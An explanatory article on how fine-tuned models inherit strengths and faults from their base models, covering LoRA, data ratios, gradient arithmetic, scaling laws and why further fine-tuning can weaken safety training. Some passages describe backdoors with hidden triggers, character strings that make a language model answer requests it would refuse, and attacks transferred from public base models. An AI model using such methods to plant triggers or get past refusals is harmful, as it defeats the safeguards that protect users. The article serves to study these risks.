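# Transfer learning, small fine-tuning datasets and the risks that deployed models inherit

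## What base models and fine-tuning are

Transfer learning means reusing what a machine-learning model learned on one task or dataset to do better on another. Its most common form is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, to change its behaviour or suit it to a task. The existing model is called the base model, and the changed model is a derivative of it. Most AI products run on derivatives, since adapting a large model costs far less than training one from scratch. Often one organisation trains the base model and another fine-tunes it. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, built its Composer 2 model on another company's base model, and public hubs such as Hugging Face host very large numbers of derivatives. Anyone who adapts someone else's base model is a downstream developer.

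A derivative keeps much of what its base model could do, which is why developers fine-tune existing models. It may also keep the base model's faults. An inherited risk is a harm that a derivative might cause because of its base model, not because of the fine-tuning data.

### Weights, loss and pretraining

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, and a model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion of them. The weights start as random numbers. A training program then runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

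The measure of wrongness is the training loss. Most language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of one. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Each training step then follows one rule:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

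The gradient measures how fast the loss would change as each weight increases, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The rule lowers the loss on whatever examples are used for training. If a prejudice or a common mistake recurs throughout the text, reproducing it also lowers the loss.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It uses a broad dataset and happens before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. Fine-tuning updates the weights by the same kind of rule, but it starts from the base model's weights instead of random ones. Some writers use "base model" only for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. But a downstream developer may also start from a model that its maker has already given instruction or safety training, and that model is then the base.

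### Forms of fine-tuning

A developer makes two separate choices: which weights may change, and what kind of example or score drives the change.

Frozen-feature fine-tuning changes the least because the developer trains only the last layer and leaves all other weights fixed. ResNet-50, a common image network, has more than 23 million weights below its last layer, which reduce a picture to 2,048 numbers. A new last layer that uses those numbers to sort pictures into ten categories has 20,490 weights, and training on the new data changes only these. In full-network fine-tuning, every weight can change, though the changes may be small.

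LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, lies between the two. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small, restricted change to add to them. If W is a table of weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where BA is the product of two much smaller tables. For a W of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, LoRA trains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the trainable share in LoRA at under 1% of a model's parameters.

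The developer also chooses the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good responses, and the model learns to predict those responses token by token. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. The usual formula also penalises drift from the model as it was at the start of the stage.

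In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of imitating supplied ones, and a program or another model scores them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. The model answers each prompt eight times, and each answer gets credit equal to its score minus the average score of the eight. If two answers to a maths problem are right (score 1) and six are wrong (score 0), the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. So this kind of training reinforces what the model can already produce at least some of the time, which depends heavily on the base model.

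### How much smaller the second dataset is

Few developers publish both their pretraining and their fine-tuning data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, does so for Olmo 3, a family of language models from late 2025 that it released with the training data, the code and the intermediate versions. Ai2 has put out newer models since, but the suite in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) consists of base models only, so it offers no fine-tuning data to compare. For the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, a version that reasons step by step before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues list these amounts:

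| Stage | Amount of data |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on web pages, academic papers, code and other text | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| "Midtraining" on selected higher-quality data | 100 billion tokens |
| Training on long documents | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion tokens (2,268,468 examples) |
| Preference tuning | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts |

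The top three rows cover the base model's training data and add up to 6.08 trillion tokens, about 134 times the 45.4 billion supervised tokens. The last two rows count pairs and prompts, so they can't be added directly. The reinforcement learning run had 1,400 steps with 64 prompts each and eight answers per prompt, or about 717,000 answers. The reported average was more than 10,000 tokens per answer, so the model generated over seven billion tokens of its own training data. Even if these are added to the supervised tokens, the base model's data is still around a hundred times larger.

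Olmo 3 Think is a heavy adaptation, and fine-tuning can use much less data. The same team also made Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of specialist models that skip the supervised and preference stages and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with 13,314 prompts. In a 2023 experiment cited by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues used only 1,000 examples to turn a pretrained language model into a strong follower of instructions. That is less than a two-thousandth of the number of supervised examples used for Olmo 3 Think.

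These ratios need careful interpretation, partly because the stages now overlap. Ai2 deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining, so its base model had already been trained on the kind of material used in fine-tuning. The ratios also don't measure effort. For the larger Olmo 3 Think, which has 32 billion weights, training the base model took about 47 days and the later stages took about nine. That is a larger share of the time than of the tokens, partly because the team ran each later stage several times to find good settings.

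A small fine-tuning dataset can still have a large effect. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the seven-billion-weight base model scored 40.0, and the same model scored 94.4 after supervised fine-tuning. The second test allowed much longer answers, which accounts for some of the gap, but the outputs clearly changed a great deal. A ratio of 134 to 1 shows where most of the model's training came from, but only an experiment can determine whether a particular fault survives fine-tuning.

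### From a remedy for scarce data to a warning

Transfer learning is much older than today's language models. Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi published a paper on it for neural networks in 1976. It was attractive mainly because it made up for scarce data. A hospital may have only a few thousand labelled scans, too few to train a good image network from random weights. A network that has already learned edges, textures and shapes from millions of ordinary photographs needs far fewer scans to become useful. A 1981 report on recognising letters showed both positive transfer, where earlier learning helped with the new task, and negative transfer, where it hindered the new task.

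Negative transfer lowers the score on the new task, so the developer has a fair chance of noticing it. A later concern was that a model could inherit faults without a visible drop in its score. The best-known statement of this concern is *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The report introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. It argued that because such models work so well across tasks, developers have a reason to build on the same few. It called this homogenization and warned that all the adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects.

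*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) pointed out that the original developer's safeguards may stop working once others fine-tune or combine the model, so a derivative can be as flawed as its base or worse. According to *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024), a flaw may surface months or even years after the base model's release, when many products already depend on the model.

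The Stanford warning is a sensible default assumption for a developer who has not checked, but the word "all" makes it too strong as a general law. Fine-tuning exists to change behaviour, and in principle it could change bad behaviour too.

### What a derivative may inherit

The word "defect" covers things that behave quite differently under fine-tuning, and it helps to keep them apart.

Ordinary tendencies are unintended habits that the base model picked up from its training data. An image classifier may rely on a picture's background to identify what is in the foreground, or a language model may link certain jobs with one sex. These tendencies show up on normal inputs, so a tester who thinks to look for them can usually measure them.

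Some weaknesses appear only when somebody alters the input, without tampering with the model. A change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label, and an odd string of characters can make a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Inheritance makes these attacks easier, because an attacker can work out a harmful alteration on a private copy of a public base model and then try it on a product built from that base, even if the product's own weights are secret. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, 2024) studied how a foundation model can be used to attack the systems built on it.

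A backdoor is behaviour that someone planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger might be a rare phrase or a small patch in the corner of an image. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so good results on ordinary tests are no evidence that it has no backdoor.

For altered inputs and backdoors, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the altered or triggered input produces the unwanted result. Researchers choose which cases to count, so rates from different papers are often not comparable. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 pictures right, and after a slight alteration it gets only 20 right, all of them among the original 80. The success rate is 75% over the 80 pictures that the classifier originally got right. Over all 100 it is 80%, because that figure includes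 the 20 pictures that the classifier already got wrong.

### What it takes to show inheritance

A fault in a fine-tuned model may come from the base model or from the fine-tuning data. In September 2026 Ai2 described how the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples, using data Ai2 had openly published from the later stages of its training. Fine-tuning data can also pass on habits from other models. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both from other developers, generated much of the reasoning in Olmo 3 Think's supervised examples, and Ettinger and colleagues had to filter out, among other things, passages that named other model developers or reflected Chinese political values. Had these stayed in, a user might have noticed the resulting habits and blamed the base model.

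To separate the possible causes, a researcher has to change the base and keep everything else the same. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) offers a definition that makes the logic visible. It writes the harm as

CI = g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down)

Here f(…) is the pretrained model, which depends on the pretraining data D_up, the model M and the pretraining method A_up. D_down and A_down are the adaptation data and method, and g is the harm that results from all of these. To test whether harm is inherited, researchers hold D_down and A_down fixed and vary f.

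A study can vary the base model by applying the same fine-tuning to a different one. If a model fine-tuned from base A gives a biased answer in 30% of test cases, and one fine-tuned identically from base B does so in 8%, the difference of 22 percentage points depends on the choice of base. The remaining 8 points could come from the fine-tuning data or from something both bases share, such as the same web pages in their pretraining data. A careful study would also repeat each run, since two runs that differ only in the random order of the examples can give different results.

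The alternative is to train a model from scratch on the fine-tuning data alone. If that model lacks the fault, pretraining is the likely source. This works for image classifiers when the fine-tuning dataset is big enough to train a passable model. It mostly fails for language models, because a randomly initialised network cannot learn to write a sentence from 1,000 examples, and bias can't be usefully measured in gibberish. The comparison is still useful for studying abilities. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to adapt random, pretrained and further-trained versions of the same models to tasks such as mathematics and translation, and found that strong performance first became achievable with the pretrained versions.

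Base models from different companies differ in size, design and data, so even a clear gap between their derivatives doesn't show which difference caused it. The cleanest experiments therefore use base models pretrained for the purpose. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports such an experiment on reasoning skills. The researchers pretrained models on 10 billion tokens of artificial problems in one setting, and mixed in simple problems from a second setting at 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning, with half of the problems from each setting, so any systematic difference between the final models must come from the pretraining mix. The same design would work for studying an inherited bias or backdoor, but downstream developers can't use it because they don't control pretraining.

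A downstream developer can often run the same test on the base model before fine-tuning it. If the base model already shows the fault at about the same rate, inheritance becomes the more likely explanation. This is not certain, because the fine-tuning data could contain the same fault and would then have produced it in a clean base model too.

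## Why a small fine-tuning dataset leaves much of the base model unchanged

A fault in a base model can survive fine-tuning because nothing in the new data relates to it. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with a single row of weights. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used such a model in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* to motivate their experiments on image classifiers, in which planted biases carried over to the fine-tuned models.

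### A model with one row of weights

A linear model multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. For an input x and weights w, the prediction is w·x, the inner product of the two lists. Salman and colleagues define a bias as a direction v in which the model is highly sensitive, so that w·v is far from zero. If the loss on an example with label y is half the squared error, its gradient is

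(w·x − y) x

The part in brackets is a single number, the size of the error, so each training step only adds some multiple of x to the weights. After any number of steps on n examples, the total change is a sum of multiples of the n inputs. The set of all such sums is called the span of the inputs. If a direction u is at right angles to every input, then u·x = 0 for all of them, so fine-tuning doesn't change w·u at all. The result also holds for logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no labels, because it changes only the multiplier.

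If a fine-tuning dataset has fewer examples than each input has numbers, the examples can't span the whole input space. A linear classifier that takes 2,048 numbers and trains on 1,000 examples therefore keeps its old weights in at least 1,048 independent directions. A particular bias is certain to survive only if it lies in those directions.

Suppose the base weights are (2, 3), and the second input represents something irrelevant, such as the background of a picture. The developer has one target example, with input (1, 0) and label 1. The base model predicts 2, so the error is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). At a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight goes from 2 to 1.9, then 1.81, and continues towards 1. The second weight doesn't change, because its input is 0. Training converges to (1, 3), and would do so even with a thousand copies of the example. The fine-tuned model gets the target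 example right but still depends on the background as much as the base model did.

Suppose the dataset also contains a second example, with input (1, 1) and label 1. The first example requires the first weight to be 1, and the second requires the two weights to add up to 1, so training ends at (1, 0). The second example removes the model's dependence on the second input, which a thousand copies of the first example did not change. Fine-tuning removes the bias when the examples cover the biased direction. The number of examples matters because small datasets usually cover fewer directions.

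Coverage can also be weak. If the second input is (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1), the only exact solution is still (1, 0), but training approaches it slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and both gradients added at each step, the second weight is still about 2.8 after 100 steps and takes about 1,350 steps to fall to 1.5. A short fine-tuning run can therefore leave a bias in place even when longer training on the same data would correct it.

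### Extending the argument to deep networks

In a deep network the gradient is no longer a multiple of the input. One example can shift weights in every layer, and those weights also serve other behaviours. A similar relation still holds for a small step, because close to the current weights the loss is nearly a straight line. Let F be the fine-tuning loss. Let B be the loss on an inherited behaviour, for example the loss on the correct answers to questions that the base model answers with a stereotype. One step of fine-tuning then gives

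change in B ≈ −η (∇F · ∇B)

where η is the learning rate and ∇ marks a gradient. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived this relation for TracIn, a method of tracing a prediction back to training examples. If the inner product is positive, the step lowers B and the fault shrinks. If it is negative, the fault gets worse. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step leaves the fault roughly where it was.

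In the two-weight model, let B be half the squared error on the input (0, 1), for which the right answer is 0. At the base weights (2, 3), B is 4.5 and its gradient is (0, 3). The example (1, 0) has gradient (1, 0), so its inner product with B's gradient is 0. The example (1, 1) has an error of 4 and a gradient of (4, 4), so the inner product is 12. At a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts that a training step on (1, 1) will lower B by 0.12, and the actual drop is 0.119. Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on a digit-recognition network with 240,000 weights. Across training steps and 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

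The inner product will often be close to zero, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) state that a random update to a model with n weights has about d/n of its squared length in any fixed set of d dimensions. If a behaviour depends on 1,000 directions in a seven-billion-weight model, a random update has about one seven-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

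Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) measured the same effect in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*. They moved the weights of three language models a distance of 0.01 along the gradient of each of five tasks. The task's loss changed 480 to 4,300 times as much as when they moved the weights the same distance in a random direction.

However, Springer and colleagues use the random update only as a baseline and argue that real fine-tuning departs from it. Maths problems and questions about nurses share much of their vocabulary and grammar, so their gradients can overlap far more than two random directions would.

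A further reason for persistence applies to whatever the base model has learned well. Once pretraining has brought a loss close to its minimum, the gradient of that loss is close to zero, and the first-order term nearly disappears. The change then depends on the next term in the expansion:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

Curvature here measures how sharply the loss bends along the direction of fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses this approximation to explain forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities during later training. A run that moves the weights a short distance through a flat region leaves the base model's abilities nearly intact. It also leaves a prejudice nearly intact if reproducing that prejudice helped the model predict its pretraining text.

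### Where the approximation fails

The formula becomes inaccurate first for large steps. In the two-weight example, with a learning rate of 1, it predicts a fall of 12 in a loss that starts at 4.5. The second weight moves from 3 to −1, and the loss actually falls by 4.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured how far the straight-line approximation holds for LoRA training on nine language models, from 82 million to seven billion weights. At a distance of 0.01 along the gradient, it held for the median run of every model. In a longer sweep of three models and five tasks, it had broken down by a distance of 0.3 in 11 of the 15 model-task pairs. These were ordinary tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, so the distances are a rough guide at best for a bias or a backdoor.

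Gradients change over many steps. In the same experiments, the main directions of one task's gradients had measurably rotated after 16 to 80 steps. Updates for two tasks could also interact, so training on A then B produced different weights from training on B then A. The learning rate at which this order effect became noticeable varied by three orders of magnitude between models and task pairs. A fine-tuning run of several hundred steps may therefore change an inherited behaviour even if its first updates are at right angles to that behaviour's gradients.

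To explain how this happens, Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain curvature conditions, a training path that starts at right angles to a set of sensitive directions bends into them. Movement in those directions then grows at least with the square of the training time, and the damage grows at least with the fourth power, so doubling the time multiplies the lower bound on the damage by 16. The theorem covers only early training, and whether a given model meets its conditions has to be tested.

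One example's relative influence on other inputs does seem to stay roughly stable throughout a fine-tuning run. Ren and Sutherland found this in language models, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on their finding. The gradients could still rotate while the same examples kept affecting the same inputs. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier theoretical work assumed that fine-tuned models stay close to a linear approximation and did not measure how close.

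The linear result also fails under weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay would pull the second weight in the example from 3 towards 0 even if the data contained only (1, 0). In practice the pull can be tiny. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model with a weight decay of 0.1 over about 470 steps, while the learning rate fell from 0.00001 to 0.000001. Those settings shrink a weight that nothing else changes by about 0.03%, which would turn 3 into 2.9992.

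The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also matters. The *LIMA* run used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the weights can leave the span of the examples. Garima and colleagues note that the inner-product formula needs a matching correction for this family of optimisers.

### How many dimensions a new task needs

The linear argument concerns the directions that data can reach. One can also count how many directions a model needs in order to learn a new task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, replaced a model's D adjustable weights with a much shorter list of d numbers:

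θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ is the base model's weights, z is a list of d trainable numbers that start at zero, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads z over all D weights. The researchers trained z for many values of d. The intrinsic dimension, written d₉₀, is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from fine-tuning every weight. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

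RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million weights, could learn to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases by training only 207 numbers, using about 3,700 examples. Learning to judge whether two questions meant the same thing took 774 numbers, with 363,000 examples. The smaller and older BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 numbers for the same tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured this count, called the intrinsic dimension, on six tasks as pretraining went on. It kept falling, although pretraining never used data from those tasks. Across published models, the intrinsic dimension was generally lower in models with more weights.

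These results suggest that pretraining gives a model most of what it needs for a new task, so fine-tuning has to make only a small adjustment. Ordinary fine-tuning may still make a larger adjustment than necessary, because it updates the full network and isn't restricted to a few directions. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't mean that few weights change, because the random projection turns 207 numbers into a change to all 355 million weights.

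Later work has trained far fewer parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used an extreme form of LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With reinforcement learning, they raised its score from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training 13 numbers on supervised examples gave 83%. The researchers argue that supervised training also has to absorb irrelevant details of the supplied answers, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning isolates what matters. They also found that larger models needed smaller updates, in line with the 2020 result.

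The headline gain of 15 points on GSM8K should be discounted somewhat, because it shrinks to under four points with a different baseline. The same paper's comparison across six maths benchmarks uses a GSM8K score from earlier work for the untrained model, 88.2%, against 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. The average over all six benchmarks is more convincing evidence of improvement. It rose from 40.3% to 53.2% with 196 trained numbers and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion trained. However, the starting model had already had instruction training, and Morris and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

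Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, show that how many numbers must be trained for a task depends heavily on how the training examples present it. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K problems with the solutions written in 14 different ways, and for each way looked for the smallest LoRA that reached a common training accuracy. Solutions written as short computer programs needed about 1.5 million trained numbers. Answers without any working needed 5.2 billion, more than the model contains, which is possible because a full-size LoRA stores two tables for each table it adapts. The formats that needed fewer trained numbers also tended to produce models that did better on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

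This method counts LoRA weights and doesn't use random projections, so its figures aren't comparable to the 207 for RoBERTa-Large. But its figures differ by more than three thousandfold on the same problems, so whether a small adjustment is enough depends on more than the base model. Training on short labels alone may force a much larger change than training on worked reasoning.

### How much data pretraining is worth

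Pretraining also reduces the amount of new data that a task requires, and Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured by how much. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from random weights and others after pretraining. For each fine-tuned model they asked how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted the formula

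D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of weights apart from those that encode vocabulary and position. The fitted constants were:

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million weights, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 142 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 from their measured curves, so the fit is good only to within about a factor of two at that point. If half of the pretraining data is other programming languages, the formula gives about 546 million characters, so a developer needs less new data when the base model's data is closer to the new task.

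Because α is so small, D_T grows slowly. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only half, and the ratio of D_T to D_F drops from 475 to 72. The fine-tuning data therefore matters more relative to the pretraining data as the fine-tuning dataset grows. The law covers only what the researchers call the low-data regime, where a developer has at most a tenth of the data needed to come within 1% of the best achievable loss.

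Outside that regime, pretraining sometimes hurt performance. When Python data was plentiful, the smallest models did better if they started from random weights. Pretrained ones failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the amount of data that should have been ample. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, and it suggests that more data may not always erase a base model's influence. However, they had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, and they say that better settings might have removed the effect or that large models might behave differently.

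D_T measures how much pre-training helps a model predict Python on average. Two fine-tuned models could have the same D_T even if only one of them kept a particular bias. A high D_T means that much of a fine-tuned model's performance comes from the base model. This makes it plausible that the model also inherited the base model's faults, but doesn't show that it inherited any particular one.

Later studies have tested the general form of the law more than its constants. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits test loss directly to the number of pretraining steps and fine-tuning examples, and notes how little earlier work there was. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found power laws on four image datasets, but with very different exponents. For the effect of model size on the error rate, the exponent was 4.882 on one dataset and −5.086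 on another. Because even the sign can change between datasets, a formula fitted to one is a poor basis for predictions about another. The values 0.18 and 0.38 are therefore best read as specific to Python and those particular models.

### Whether fine-tuning mainly brings out what pretraining taught

In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues proposed a more sweeping account, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning it to be an assistant mainly teaches it which format to answer in. If this is right, a developer who fine-tunes a model on polite, well-organised answers may thoroughly change its style without correcting its factual errors.

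Their evidence came from the 1,000-example model already mentioned, a 65-billion-weight LLaMA fine-tuned on about 750,000 tokens. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its answers equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained on human feedback, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. With a smaller LLaMA, up to 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve answer quality, as rated by ChatGPT. Adding 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues took such a large gain from so few examples as a sign that the base model already had the ability.

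However, general helpfulness ratings reward good presentation, which should be easy to teach according to the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) measured presentation and correctness separately. On tasks such as maths and multi-step reasoning, style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but task performance kept rising as a power of the number of examples. Error analysis tied the later gains to better reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objected that earlier studies had shown only that superficial methods work to a certain degree. It retrained only the final linear layer, which wasn't enough for good performance on reasoning tasks.

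Part of the dispute was about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced the word with a quantity:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, given a model's weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or adapter weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many difficult tasks. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K, while none of the base models tested had scored above 29.6% unaided. In the earlier comparison of random and pretrained weights, the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights. These program lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

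An adaptation of 545 bytes is too small to correct thousands of separate habits one by one, although a short instruction might suppress many of them together. The best results required much longer programs. For SmolLM3, a three-billion-weight model, the GSM8K score kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore accept the critics' finding that fine-tuning can add more than it does with a few examples. They reject the final-layer test because it produced neither short programs nor high scores, and they see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a linear layer can extract it.

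More recently, *Represented but misread* (2026) used causal interventions on language models at several stages of training and found that the stages after pretraining mainly changed how a model reads out what it represents about a text, and changed the representation itself much less. This fits the hypothesis and suggests that a fault can disappear from a model's answers while its basis remains in the model. The results did not fully match the hypothesis, because in some models, including Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 Think, less information was available at the point where the model gives its answer.

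Persistence may also vary by task. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models pretrained on nine different data mixtures, before and after supervised fine-tuning, and measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For commonsense questions, the mixtures that gave better calibration before fine-tuning also tended to give better calibration afterwards, with correlations of 0.73 at 240 million weights and 0.54 at one billion. For natural-language inference, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the correlations were −0.41 and −0.40. With only nine mixtures, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in magnitude to pass the usual 5% test of significance, so only the 0.73 correlation is significant. The negative correlation appeared at both model sizes, so it is worth testing again, but the evidence is too weak to establish an exception.

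## Why further fine-tuning can weaken safety training first

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to answer sensitive ones with care. A model's maker adds it after pretraining, usually with far less data. If a downstream developer then fine-tunes the model on harmless material, it may keep prejudices from pretraining but lose some of its refusals, even though the new data relates to neither. Near-perpendicular gradients would protect both behaviours equally, so they don't explain why the refusals would weaken first.

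### The elasticity theorem

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation based on the sizes of the datasets. It calls a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour elasticity, and derives it by treating training as compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can encode that token in −log₂ p bits. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the training loss, so a model that predicts a dataset better also compresses it better.

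Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree in which every path is a possible reply and every branch has a probability. A model of limited size captures only the top levels of the tree. When a model learns several datasets together, its branch probabilities are averages of theirs, weighted by dataset size. The compression rate γ of a dataset is its encoded length divided by its original length. To compare datasets, the researchers define a normalised compression rate:

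normalised rate = log M − γ

M is the number of endpoints in the truncated tree, so log M is the length of a code that treats all endpoints as equally likely.

The theorem concerns a large dataset D₁, such as the pretraining data, a much smaller one D₂, such as the safety data, and a still smaller addition D₃. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ now stand for the normalised rates of D₁ and D₂, then for large k and small l

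dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means "of the same order of magnitude as". The addition therefore disturbs the fit to each earlier dataset roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where dataset size corresponds to stiffness. Both springs carry the same force, so the stiffer one stretches less.

Suppose a model has learned from a trillion tokens of pretraining text and a billion tokens of safety data, so k is 1,000. A developer then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of other data. If the normalised rate for the pretraining text shifts by 0.0001, the rate for the safety data shifts by on the order of 0.1.

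The real ratio could be far from 1,000, because Θ hides a constant. In the proof, this constant is α², where α is a large number that describes how quickly extreme values become rare in the assumed data distribution. If α were 10, further fine-tuning would disturb the safety data only about 10 times as much as the pretraining text.

The direction of the change is also unclear. Ji and colleagues treat a smaller normalised rate as better compression, so they interpret the rise in both rates in their theorem as a worse fit. But under their formula, a shorter code gives a larger normalised rate. If log M is 3 bits, a code of 2 bits gives a rate of 1 and a better code of 1.5 bits gives 1.5. Taken literally, the theorem therefore implies that the added data improves the fit to both datasets. The ratio between the two changes is the same either way, but only experiments can establish that the fit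 to safety data gets worse.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets pooled together. In practice, pretraining comes first, then safety training, then training on the downstream developer's data. The formula does not account for order, so the result would be the same if safety training had come before pretraining. The theorem is better read as an analogy for sequential training than as a derivation of its effects.

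The proof also requires the datasets to be independent and their probabilities to all follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large and most are small. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as their main theoretical limitation. D₃ also has to be much smaller than the safety data, so the theorem doesn't cover a developer who fine-tunes on as much data as the maker used for safety training.

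### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. One, called resistance, is that a model moves towards its earlier state more easily than away from it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, saving a snapshot after each third of the data. They then trained earlier snapshots on the replies of later ones (forwards) and later snapshots on the replies of earlier ones (reverse). Training loss was lower in reverse in all 27 comparisons. For the smaller Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the loss between the first two snapshots was 0.159 in reverse and 0.202 forwards.

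The two directions use different target texts, so that consistency might arise because the earlier snapshots' replies are easier to predict. The gaps were also smallest on safety data, which matters most for this argument, at only 0.0007 to 0.0142 for the two Llama 2 models.

The other prediction, rebound, is that a model trained further in one direction reverts faster when later data pushes the other way. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and the smaller Llama 2 on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews in one task, safe replies in the other), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with better scores, dropped faster after a little negative training, and then declined more slowly. A model with a higher score also has more room to drop, so the steeper decline does not by itself prove a pull towards pretraining.

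In the film review tests, models trained first on negative examples also rebounded quickly once they were trained on positive ones, so rebound is not limited to good behaviour.

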